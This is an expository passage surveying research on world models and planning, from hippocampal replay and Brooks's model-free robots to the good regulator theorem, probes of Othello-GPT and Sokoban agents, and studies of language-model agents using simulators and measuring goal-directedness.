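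Newer work suggests that this damage also affects what people consider when they plan. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, patients overlooked relevant information and didn't look as far ahead. They also did a two-step task, but neither they nor the healthy comparison group showed any model-based planning in it, so the task couldn't show whether the damage had reduced this kind of planning.

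Milder gaps between intention and action are common, as with drinking. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* followed people with alcohol use disorder in their daily lives. How model-based their choices were in the two-step task had no clear relation to the severity of their disorder, but it helped predict whether their intentions about drinking affected what they drank.

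### What memory replays

A brain can save time on planning by doing some of it in advance. When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells often fire in the same order as on an earlier run, but many times faster. This is called *replay*, and it can run forwards or backwards. It resembles the imagined steps of Sutton's Dyna.

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) asked which memories an animal should replay if it can replay only a few. They gave each possible replay a value,

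value of replaying state s = gain(s) × need(s)

where the gain is how much more reward the animal would get on each visit to s if the replay improved its choice there, and the need is how often it expects to visit s in future, with later visits counting less.

Suppose the parcel robot could gain 6 units per visit by reconsidering what to do at the locked gate, and 1 unit per trip by reconsidering its choice at the start. If it usually takes the short corridor, it will reach the gate on about 3 of its next 10 trips. Over those 10 trips, thinking about the gate is worth 3 × 6 = 18 units and thinking about the start is worth 10 × 1 = 10, so it should think about the gate first. A robot that usually takes the long corridor reaches the gate only once in 20 trips, or an average of 0.5 times in 10. For that robot, thinking about the gate is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 units, so it should think about the start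 first.

Mattar and Daw's formula explains why replay runs in both directions. When a rat finds unexpected food, it gains most from updating the spot just before the food. Each update moves the largest gain one step further back, so the replay runs backwards. When the rat is about to set off, it most needs information about the places just ahead, so the replay runs forwards. In simulations, the formula reproduced many patterns that other researchers had recorded in rats.

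It is less clear that real brains choose which memories to replay this way. An animal can't know exactly how much a replay would improve a choice without knowing the replay's result, so its brain could at best use a rough estimate. Some recordings of brain activity also don't fit the idea. In 2019, Alyssa Carey and colleagues let rats choose between food and water after depriving them of one or the other. The rats usually went to the side that had what they lacked, but their replays favoured the opposite side. Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that replay in rats reflected places the animals had visited and didn't predict where they would go next. Replay may serve mainly to keep memories from fading, in which case it would help planning only indirectly, by preserving the model.

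### What attention leaves out

A planner can also save effort by using a simpler model. Someone crossing a crowded room has to notice the sofa in their way but can ignore the pictures on the wall. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) calls such a simplified picture of a task a *construal*, and proposes that people choose one by balancing how useful it is against how complicated it is:

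value of construal c = U(plan made with c) − cost(c)

U is how well the plan would work in the real world, which still contains the objects left out of the construal. The cost is the number of objects in the construal. Suppose the sofa blocks the direct route, and ignoring it would add six steps. If keeping an object in mind counts as much as one extra step, the sofa is worth including. A lamp in the far corner wouldn't affect the route, so including it would only add to the cost.

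The researchers tested this with mazes on a computer screen. People planned a route around several obstacles, then said how aware they had been of each one or tried to remember where it was. As the model predicted, people were more aware of the obstacles that mattered to the best plan and remembered them better, although all of them were equally visible.

MuZero also leaves out details, but it learns one way to simplify a game over millions of moves, while a person seems to make a new simplification for each maze. But the formula has the same weakness as Mattar and Daw's. To learn whether they could ignore an obstacle, a person would have to plan both with and without it, which takes more effort than including it. People presumably use rules that take less effort, such as looking first at whatever lies between them and the goal. The researchers list how people acquire these strategies as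 an open question.

Leaving things out of a plan also changes what an observer can conclude from someone's behaviour. A driver who passes very close to a parked van may not mind the risk, or may have planned without considering the van. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) presents a method for interpreting people's actions that accounts for the second possibility. The method assumes that people plan well with a simplified picture, and infers from their actions what they were attending to. The maze experiments give some independent evidence for this assumption.

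### When to stop thinking

Even with a simple model, a planner has to decide when to stop thinking. Suppose a person can choose between a route worth 3 and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Without further thought, they should take the uncertain route, which is worth 5 on average. If they first work out its actual value, they can take it when it is worth 10 and take the known route when it is worth 0, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The extra thought adds 1.5 on average, so it is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that. If the known route were worth 11, learning the value of the uncertain one could not change the decision, so further thought would be wasted.

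Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) calculated the best way to plan on this principle and compared it with what people do. Thoughts are hard to observe, so they hid rewards along branching routes and had people uncover them with the mouse before choosing a route. This showed which steps people considered, in what order, and when they stopped. People changed their strategy to suit the rewards, and the optimal method described their planning better than any single rule of thumb, such as always following the most promising route first. People also departed from the optimal method in consistent ways, and Callaway and colleagues suspect this is due to mental limits that their model leaves out.

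In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues gave people short planning problems in which the best sequence of moves sometimes began with a large loss. People had practised the moves beforehand and knew what each one did, but they tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as they reached the loss, even when later rewards would have more than made up for it. Similarly, a chess player who never looks past the sacrifice of a queen can miss the checkmate that follows.

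## Does a capable agent need a world model at all?

A rat that acts from habit may still have a model of its maze without using it. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines at MIT that had no such model and argued that other engineers should do the same.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

When Brooks published "Intelligence without representation" in 1991, most mobile robots turned camera images into a description of the room, planned a route from it and then followed the route. Brooks argued that the description was the problem. Deciding which features of a room matter is most of the work, and researchers had been doing it themselves before giving their programs a list of objects. A plan based on the description also goes wrong when someone moves a chair. Brooks preferred robots that keep sensing the world and use it instead of an internal model, because the world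 is always up to date and includes every detail.

His first robot of this kind had three layers of control, each of which connected sensors to motors without comparing possible futures. The lowest layer treated every nearby object as a force pushing the robot away, which kept it clear of walls and people. The second picked a new direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles.

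Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, collected empty drink cans from desks. One behaviour drove it towards anything shaped like a table, and another turned it to face anything shaped like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and when something came between the fingers, the hand closed. These parts coordinated through their physical effects, without sending each other messages. If someone put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would carry it off just like a can it had found.

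Brooks also argued from evolution that moving around and reacting are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Getting from single cells to insects took about three billion years, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. But he didn't reject every kind of internal state. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his essay, quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all.

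Herbert can rely on looking because what it needs is in front of it. The parcel robot can't see the locked gate until it has already chosen a corridor. It could still manage without a model by forming a habit over many trips, but the habit would go out of date if the parcels or the key policy changed.

### The outfielder's rule

Baseball outfielders may be able to catch a ball by following a simple visual rule instead of predicting its path, even though they have to start running long before it comes down. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) credits the rule to Seville Chapman.

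Suppose a ball flies straight towards the fielder at a horizontal speed v and will land after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the ball is still v(T − t) away. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by this distance:

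tan γ = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

The unknown landing time cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate. For a ball that travels at 20 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds, the tangent looks like this to a fielder who stands still:

| Time since the hit | Ball will land 10 m in front | Ball will land on the fielder | Ball will land 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
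| 1 second | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.47 |

The fielder should run forward if the growth slows and back if it speeds up. A fielder who keeps the growth steady will reach the right place as the ball arrives. Another rule is to run so that the ball seems to trace a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither rule requires the fielder to predict where the ball will be.

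Chapman's visual rule and trajectory prediction usually lead to similar running paths, so researchers have to create unusual flights to tell them apart. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's flight in mid-air and found that the fielders' movements fitted Chapman's rule better than trajectory prediction. Warren said the finding went against the popular view that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads (Brown University, 2010).

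Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, changed gravity instead, making it 10 per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth in some trials. They compared Chapman's rule, extended to cover sideways running, with a model in which the fielder keeps estimating the remaining flight time:

T_c = 2sγ̇ / gθ

This formula holds at the start of the flight. In it, s is the ball's size, θ is how large it looks, and γ̇ is how fast the angle is rising. Someone who assumes Earth's gravity when the real pull is stronger will overestimate the time left. The 11 people in the analysis changed their paths with gravity as this model predicted, and Chapman's rule couldn't reproduce the pattern even with extra adjustable settings. The best fit came from a mixture that weighted Earth's gravity at 19 per cent and the simulated gravity at 81 per cent.

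This experiment gave people more reason to predict than an ordinary catch does. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and the participants had to go where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had arrived. But gravity affected the participants' paths before the ball vanished. Aguado and López-Moliner also note that under normal gravity their model and the visual rule make almost the same predictions, so Fink's results don't contradict their model. Their fielder uses a small world model, with two physical constants, and corrects its predictions by continuing to watch the ball.

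Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach a ball at all. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that fielders don't base this judgment on Chapman's visual rule.

The rule works only for objects that fall with roughly constant acceleration, so even someone who only follows the rule benefits from some physics. *Computational elements of natural vision* examines why people would use such rules and describes a model of catching as an optimal control problem. An optimal controller for falling balls might look much like a simple rule. But the fielder can't use the rule to predict other things about the ball, such as how high it will go.

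### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that a controller has to resemble the thing it controls. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, because it has to regulate its surroundings well enough for its owner to survive. The paper's title became a slogan, but the theorem in it proves much less than the title states.

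Their setup has a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. If it always matches its action to the weather, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero. If it sometimes turns on the heating in mild weather, the room is sometimes at 25 °C and the entropy goes up. (A controller that kept the room at a steady 50 °C would also score perfectly.)

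The proof has two steps. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the outcome that is already more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator can't be optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions it might take in a given state must therefore have the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them, so its action is a function of the state:

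R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the good regulator paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". One of his objections is that the proof assumes the regulator can already see the system's full state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Another is that almost anything counts as a model. A regulator that copies its input to its output qualifies, however complicated the system is. So does a lamp that is always on, if that is the best policy, because a constant is a function of the state. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

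Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and must store as little as possible from the first stage for use in the second. The later information determines which of many possible tasks the regulator faces. If any difference in the regulator's beliefs about the system would change the best action in at least one of these tasks, then the stored information must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states.

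The parcel robot can show why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose it finds out in the morning how likely the staff are to hand over a key, and is told later what the day's parcel is worth. If k is the chance of getting a key and V is the value of the parcel, the short corridor is better when

V(1 − k) < 10

as long as asking for the key is worthwhile. If every parcel is worth 15, the robot only has to remember whether k was above one third, which is a single yes or no. If parcels can have any value, it has to remember k itself. With k = 0.5 it should switch to the long corridor for parcels worth more than 20, and with k = 0.6 for those worth more than 25. A robot that confuses the two chances will make a mistake on some parcels worth between 20 and 25.

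Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the slogan in a different way. They prove that whenever an agent can keep a system within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment. Each belief is a set of states that the environment might be in, and the beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. The observer chooses this interpretation, and another observer could choose a different one. The beliefs may also be trivial, as when an observer interprets the always-on lamp as believing that the weather might be anything. Virgo and colleagues use trivial beliefs to account for robots that seem to manage without a model.

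### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The parcel robot's choices would also reveal its belief about the key. If it switches to the long corridor at a value of 25, its k must be 0.6. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this idea. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone can recover an approximate transition function from it just by seeing what it would do when given different goals.

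The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it always has at least two actions, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is given a goal and never chooses its actions at random. A goal requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next time step or eventually. Several of these requirements can form a sequence, and the number of requirements in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by fixing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

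The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent works inside.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the parcel robot is to get a key, and it can return to the gate as often as it likes. We tell it to ask ten times and give it two ways to win. It can first press a green button, and then it wins if at most r requests succeed. Or it can press a red button, and then it wins if more than r succeed. When the true chance is 0.5, the bets look like this:

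| r | Chance of winning with green | Chance of winning with red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | red |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green between r = 4 and r = 5. If the true chance were 0.7, it would switch between r = 6 and r = 7. We can therefore estimate the probability from where the agent switches, and more requests make the estimate more precise.

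Less reliable agents give a blurrier reading. With δ = 0.5, the robot needs only half the best possible chance of winning, so it could press either button at r = 4 or 5. It would still have to press red at r = 3 and green at r = 6. By repeating this for every state, action and result, an investigator can build up the whole transition function. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

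|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth n | Limit with δ = 0.1 | Limit with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on very long goals. The limit on the model's error is less informative for rare events. With goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit for an event with a true probability of 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

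Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals an agent could handle.

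A second theorem covers agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't use its choices to bound the transition probabilities. A robot that only wants to maximise its chance of being in the office after one step needs to know that the long corridor is more likely to get it there, but not that the chances are 0.95 and 0.7.

### Random choices and hidden states

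*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that are only partly observable. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires δ to be less than one half. The key example shows why. A robot that picks a button by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever r is. This is always at least half the best possible chance, so the robot can reach δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about how often requests succeed.

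Random choice also makes the recovered model less accurate. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, Cifuentes's limit on the error at depth 101 is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't choose at random. But he also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals. The original theorem covers all goals up to a certain depth, and their number grows doubly exponentially with depth. Cifuentes needs only the goals that combine two alternatives.

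### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in the sense that a sufficiently general agent's policy must contain the information in a world model. But an agent could acquire that information while learning only from rewards, so engineers don't necessarily have to build a separate model or train one directly.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could act from a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An investigator could recover the transition function from this table by the same method, even though the agent only looks up entries and never predicts anything. Someone must have known or discovered the right entries, but they could have discarded their model afterwards.

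A sceptic could add that the proof depends heavily on its choice of goals. These goals amount to bets about how often outcomes occur, and an agent that always picks the right side obviously has information about those frequencies. Few animals or robots ever face such bets. Richens and colleagues can reply that ordinary choices, like whether to fix a machine or fetch an engineer, also depend on which outcome is more likely. But an agent that makes a few everyday choices well may have only a rough model, because those choices reveal much less than a systematic series of bets.

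Brooks's examples are compatible with the theorem because they have a narrow range of goals. Herbert collects cans, and an outfielder using Chapman's rule only has to catch the ball. AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee proved nearly optimal without an explicit world model, also pursues a single reward. An agent needs the information in a world model when it has to handle many goals that take many steps.

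### A board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model they had trained to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In this board game, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

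Its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games.

Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small networks that predict a fact from another network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error of less than 2 per cent. But a probe might itself compute the board from the moves, so they also changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no real game could reach. Its predictions therefore depended on the board state represented in its activity.

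The first probes had to be fairly complex, because simple ones that only took weighted sums got about a fifth of the squares wrong. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network had encoded the board this way, which suits a game whose rules are the same for both colours.

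Other researchers studied how the network updates the board and reported in 2024 that it uses many separate rules. For example, one part of the network might mark a particular disc as flipped when a certain move is made next to certain occupied squares. These rules overlap and together usually give the right answer, but they don't form one general procedure for flipping a line of discs.

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict can produce an internal state that affects a system's output. The probes found a representation of the current board, but they didn't show that the network looks ahead. Its training also gave it no incentive to look ahead, since it rewarded predicting likely moves and never winning.

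### Plans inside a model-free agent

The puzzle game Sokoban is hard to solve without planning, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one bad push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to solve Sokoban levels from rewards alone. They gave it no world model or search procedure, but its three layers had a running memory and processed the scene three times before each move.

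The network solved nearly all the ordinary levels it hadn't seen in training. It also solved more of the harder levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait a few steps before its first move. A fixed set of habits wouldn't improve with extra time, so they suggested that the network had learned something like planning.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves by training simple probes on the agent's network. For every square of the level, the probes read the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a route for the agent and each box. The routes appeared in the network before the agent acted on them, and they improved as the network processed the scene. The network extended routes forward from boxes and backward from their destinations, and changed routes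 that ran into obstacles.

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether they guide the agent. Some specially designed levels had a short route and a longer one to the same place. When the researchers wrote the longer route into the network's activity, the agent usually took it.

In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network sometimes moved in circles early in a level, and that most of these detours disappeared when they gave it extra computing time at the start. The circling had apparently given it time to compute a plan. In 2025, they traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a transition function, and the network uses them to extend a planned path one square at a time. When the path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps,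 so another path can replace it.

This is much better evidence of planning than the theorem could provide, because the researchers found both the predicted moves and the mechanism that uses them. An agent that its designers call model-free can therefore contain both a planner and a partial world model. This agent is still a specialist, because its network is shaped like the grid it plays on and all its levels have the same goal. The results don't show that it could use its model for anything else.

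### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can also predict very well with an incoherent internal model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the models almost always produced legal turns. For a model trained on the shortest routes, a probe could identify the current junction about nine times in ten.

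Vafa and colleagues thought these tests were too easy. In a version of Connect Four with very tall columns, for example, a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns rarely fill up. It would therefore do well on these tests without keeping track of the board.

They therefore tested whether a model treats the same situation the same way. Suppose two taxis reach the same junction by different streets and are going to the same place. Both have the same legal moves from there, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The model trained on the shortest routes passed this test only about a tenth of the time. When the researchers used its directions to reconstruct the map it seemed to be following, the result included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

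These errors affected behaviour as soon as the journey left the usual route. When the researchers forced random detours at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random journeys coped much better with detours and passed the consistency test about half the time. Similarly, a network trained on random Othello games represented the board fairly coherently, while one trained on championship games didn't. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what can happen, so a system can predict them well without learning the rest.

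This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes competence at many goals. The taxi model was good at one kind of task, giving directions for ordinary journeys, and could do this without learning the real map.

In 2025, Vafa and three colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. They trained a network on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its force predictions were poor. The formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers found a related problem in Othello, where some networks tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same next moves.

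A system can predict motion without a model of forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, long before Newton explained them, and astronomers could use his laws to predict where Mars would be. A network that had learned something like Kepler's laws would have a useful world model for undisturbed orbits. Its predictions would be wrong when a rocket engine pushed a probe off its path, because the new path depends on the force. An agent steering the probe would need to predict the effect of that push.

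## Do language-model agents use the world models available to them?

Language models can learn a partial model of a game or a city from text alone. Researchers can also give them an exact model and test whether they use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in a copy of their environment before taking them. Most of the agents did worse with the copy than without it.

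### Nine agents and an exact simulator

The agents were nine vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Four came from OpenAI's GPT family, two from Meta's Llama 4 and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each attempted four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a gift box without falling into a hole. In the navigation task, it had to find something in an indoor scene and get as close to it as possible. The other two tasks were moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. Each attempt lasted at most 15 turns, with up to three actions per turn.

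When an agent asked for a simulation, the software copied the current state of the environment, carried out the proposed actions in the copy and showed the agent up to three pictures of what happened. The simulations were accurate, so the experiment tested how well the agents used a world model rather than how good the model was.

Qian and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no information about the simulator. In the second, their instructions described it with examples, and they could choose whether to use it. In the third, they had to simulate their actions before taking them. The table gives the average success rate in each condition and, for the second, the share of attempts in which the agents ran at least one simulation.

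| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Forced to simulate | How often it simulated by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |
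| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |

In a study by Qian and colleagues, an optional simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models, by one or two points. Their abstract describes losses of up to 5 per cent, but the average for Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator more than any other model, fell by 8 points. Forcing the agents to simulate lowered all nine averages, and GPT-4o-mini then failed almost every time.

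Simulation seems to have helped in one case that the averages don't show, GPT-5 playing FrozenLake. GPT-5 succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts without the simulator, 89 per cent when it could choose to simulate, and 91 per cent when it had to. The game is short and one step into a hole ends it, so a preview is especially useful.

The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about space and movement in pictures. There was no environment to copy, so the models could use a video generator, Wan2.1, to show what a described change would look like. Most models hardly ever used it and GPT-5 never did, but the Llama models used it for more than a third of the questions. Access to the generator changed no model's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

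### What the agents did with their predictions

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to decisions about what to simulate, how to read the result, and when to act on it. They illustrate the use of a simulator with an agent that is trapped in a room and could try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. The agent might never simulate the vent, or might waste a turn simulating something it could already see. It might ask a vague question and get back a picture that doesn't show where the vent leads. Or it might see that the vent leads outside and then run more simulations instead of climbing in.

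In the agent tasks, the most common problems were of this last kind. Agents got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. In the picture questions, the main problem was unclear requests, which produced ambiguous pictures that confused the model further.

Agents also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured, to confirm it. A planner like the one in V-JEPA 2 gets its benefit from comparing hundreds of action sequences, and a single rollout gives it nothing to compare. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should list several possibilities, simulate each and choose the one that best fits what it sees.

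The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the success rates. The researchers read 60 cases and drew up eight categories of success and eight of failure. GPT-4o then sorted all the cases into these categories. It agreed with the researchers about the main cause in 49 of the original 60, but they had used those same cases to create the categories. They checked 20 more and found GPT-4o's explanations reasonable.

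### How much of the loss came from the test?

Some of the changes that Qian and colleagues count as help or harm from the simulator were not caused by it. In the navigation task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B ran a simulation in only one of 300 attempts. Yet with access to the simulator, it solved 46 problems that it had failed without access, and failed 47 that it had solved. Almost all of these changes must have come from the longer instructions or from ordinary variation between runs. Each model tried each problem only once per condition, so GPT-5's average gain of one point is very weak evidence that access helped.

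The limit of 15 turns probably also made simulation look worse. In the procedure the researchers describe, a simulation uses up a turn, just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates before every real action has only seven turns to act. GPT-5 took 7.5 turns on average in the navigation task without the simulator. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns doing so. GPT-5-mini went from 7.2 steps without the simulator to 13.3 with forced use, although the researchers say that the number of steps hardly differed between conditions. The turn limit could partly explain why attempts with more simulations tended to fail, but agents may also have simulated more on difficult problems.

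The agents also had some reason to distrust the simulator. The instructions described its output as "predictive, not authoritative", although for the agent tasks that output came from an exact copy of the environment.

The result is still interesting, since someone who knows that simulations are costly should run fewer of them and choose them well. But the study tested only nine models from 2024 and 2025, with instructions and no practice. It left out Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude because of the cost, and it can't show what a newer model would do or what an agent could learn.

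### Working out the right action and taking another

An agent can also work out what it should do and then do something else. Neurologists see this in some patients with frontal lobe damage, and AI researchers call it the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Google's Gemma 2 models with a game called a *multi-armed bandit*. Each turn, the player presses one of several buttons, which give different average rewards. To do well, the player must try enough buttons to find a good one without using too many turns on bad ones.

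A standard rule for this game, UCB, adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often, and any button not yet pressed comes first. MuZero's search uses a similar bonus to choose which branch to explore.

The researchers asked the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games of 50 turns each, it identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58 per cent) much more often than the one its calculation favoured (21 per cent). For example, it might work out that it should try the blue button for the first time, then press red again because red had paid well. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.)

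In ordinary play with ten buttons, this model tried an average of only 6.5 per game. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm. It could choose well among options it had tried, but it didn't explore enough on its own.

The model had already done the planning, but the result didn't determine what it did. Poor prediction of the next state doesn't explain this failure, because only the player's knowledge changes from turn to turn in this game. The models in this study are small and old by current standards, and the researchers say larger ones also need testing.

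### Training an agent to use what it knows

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each action, and training strengthened the reasoning and actions that led to more reward. The smallest model tried fewer of the buttons after 10,000 updates than before training, but 12 percentage points more after 30,000. Giving it one extra point for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

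Training also helped in noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The smallest model's average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against an opponent that used tree search, it rose from −0.95 to 0, the equivalent of a draw. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured that gap in the largest model and trained only the smaller ones, so the results are better evidence that training increases exploration.

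Training an agent to consult a simulator is harder, because a reward for using it could teach the agent to use it all the time. Qian and colleagues propose starting with good examples of when to simulate, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards useful and varied requests and penalises repeated ones. They also suggest rewarding the agent for reducing its own uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of four routes is open, and all four are equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it simulates one route, there is a quarter chance that it finds the open one and has no uncertainty left. Otherwise three routes remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On average the simulation reduces the uncertainty by

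2 − 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 0.8 bits

If the agent simulates the same route again, it learns nothing and gets no reward. But the designers would have to define the uncertainty carefully, because an agent that earned the same reward for learning the colour of the doors could spend all its turns on facts that don't affect its choice.

Qian and colleagues propose these methods without testing them. They also describe work by others that trains agents to make predictions, such as what a program will do, before giving an answer. They say this usually takes a lot of retraining and computing power. It also leaves open whether the agent will ask for a prediction at the right moment.

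### Measuring how hard a model tries

When a model does badly at a task, it may lack an ability that the task requires, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by measuring the abilities first. They define *goal-directedness* as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

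GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it didn't complete the task perfectly.

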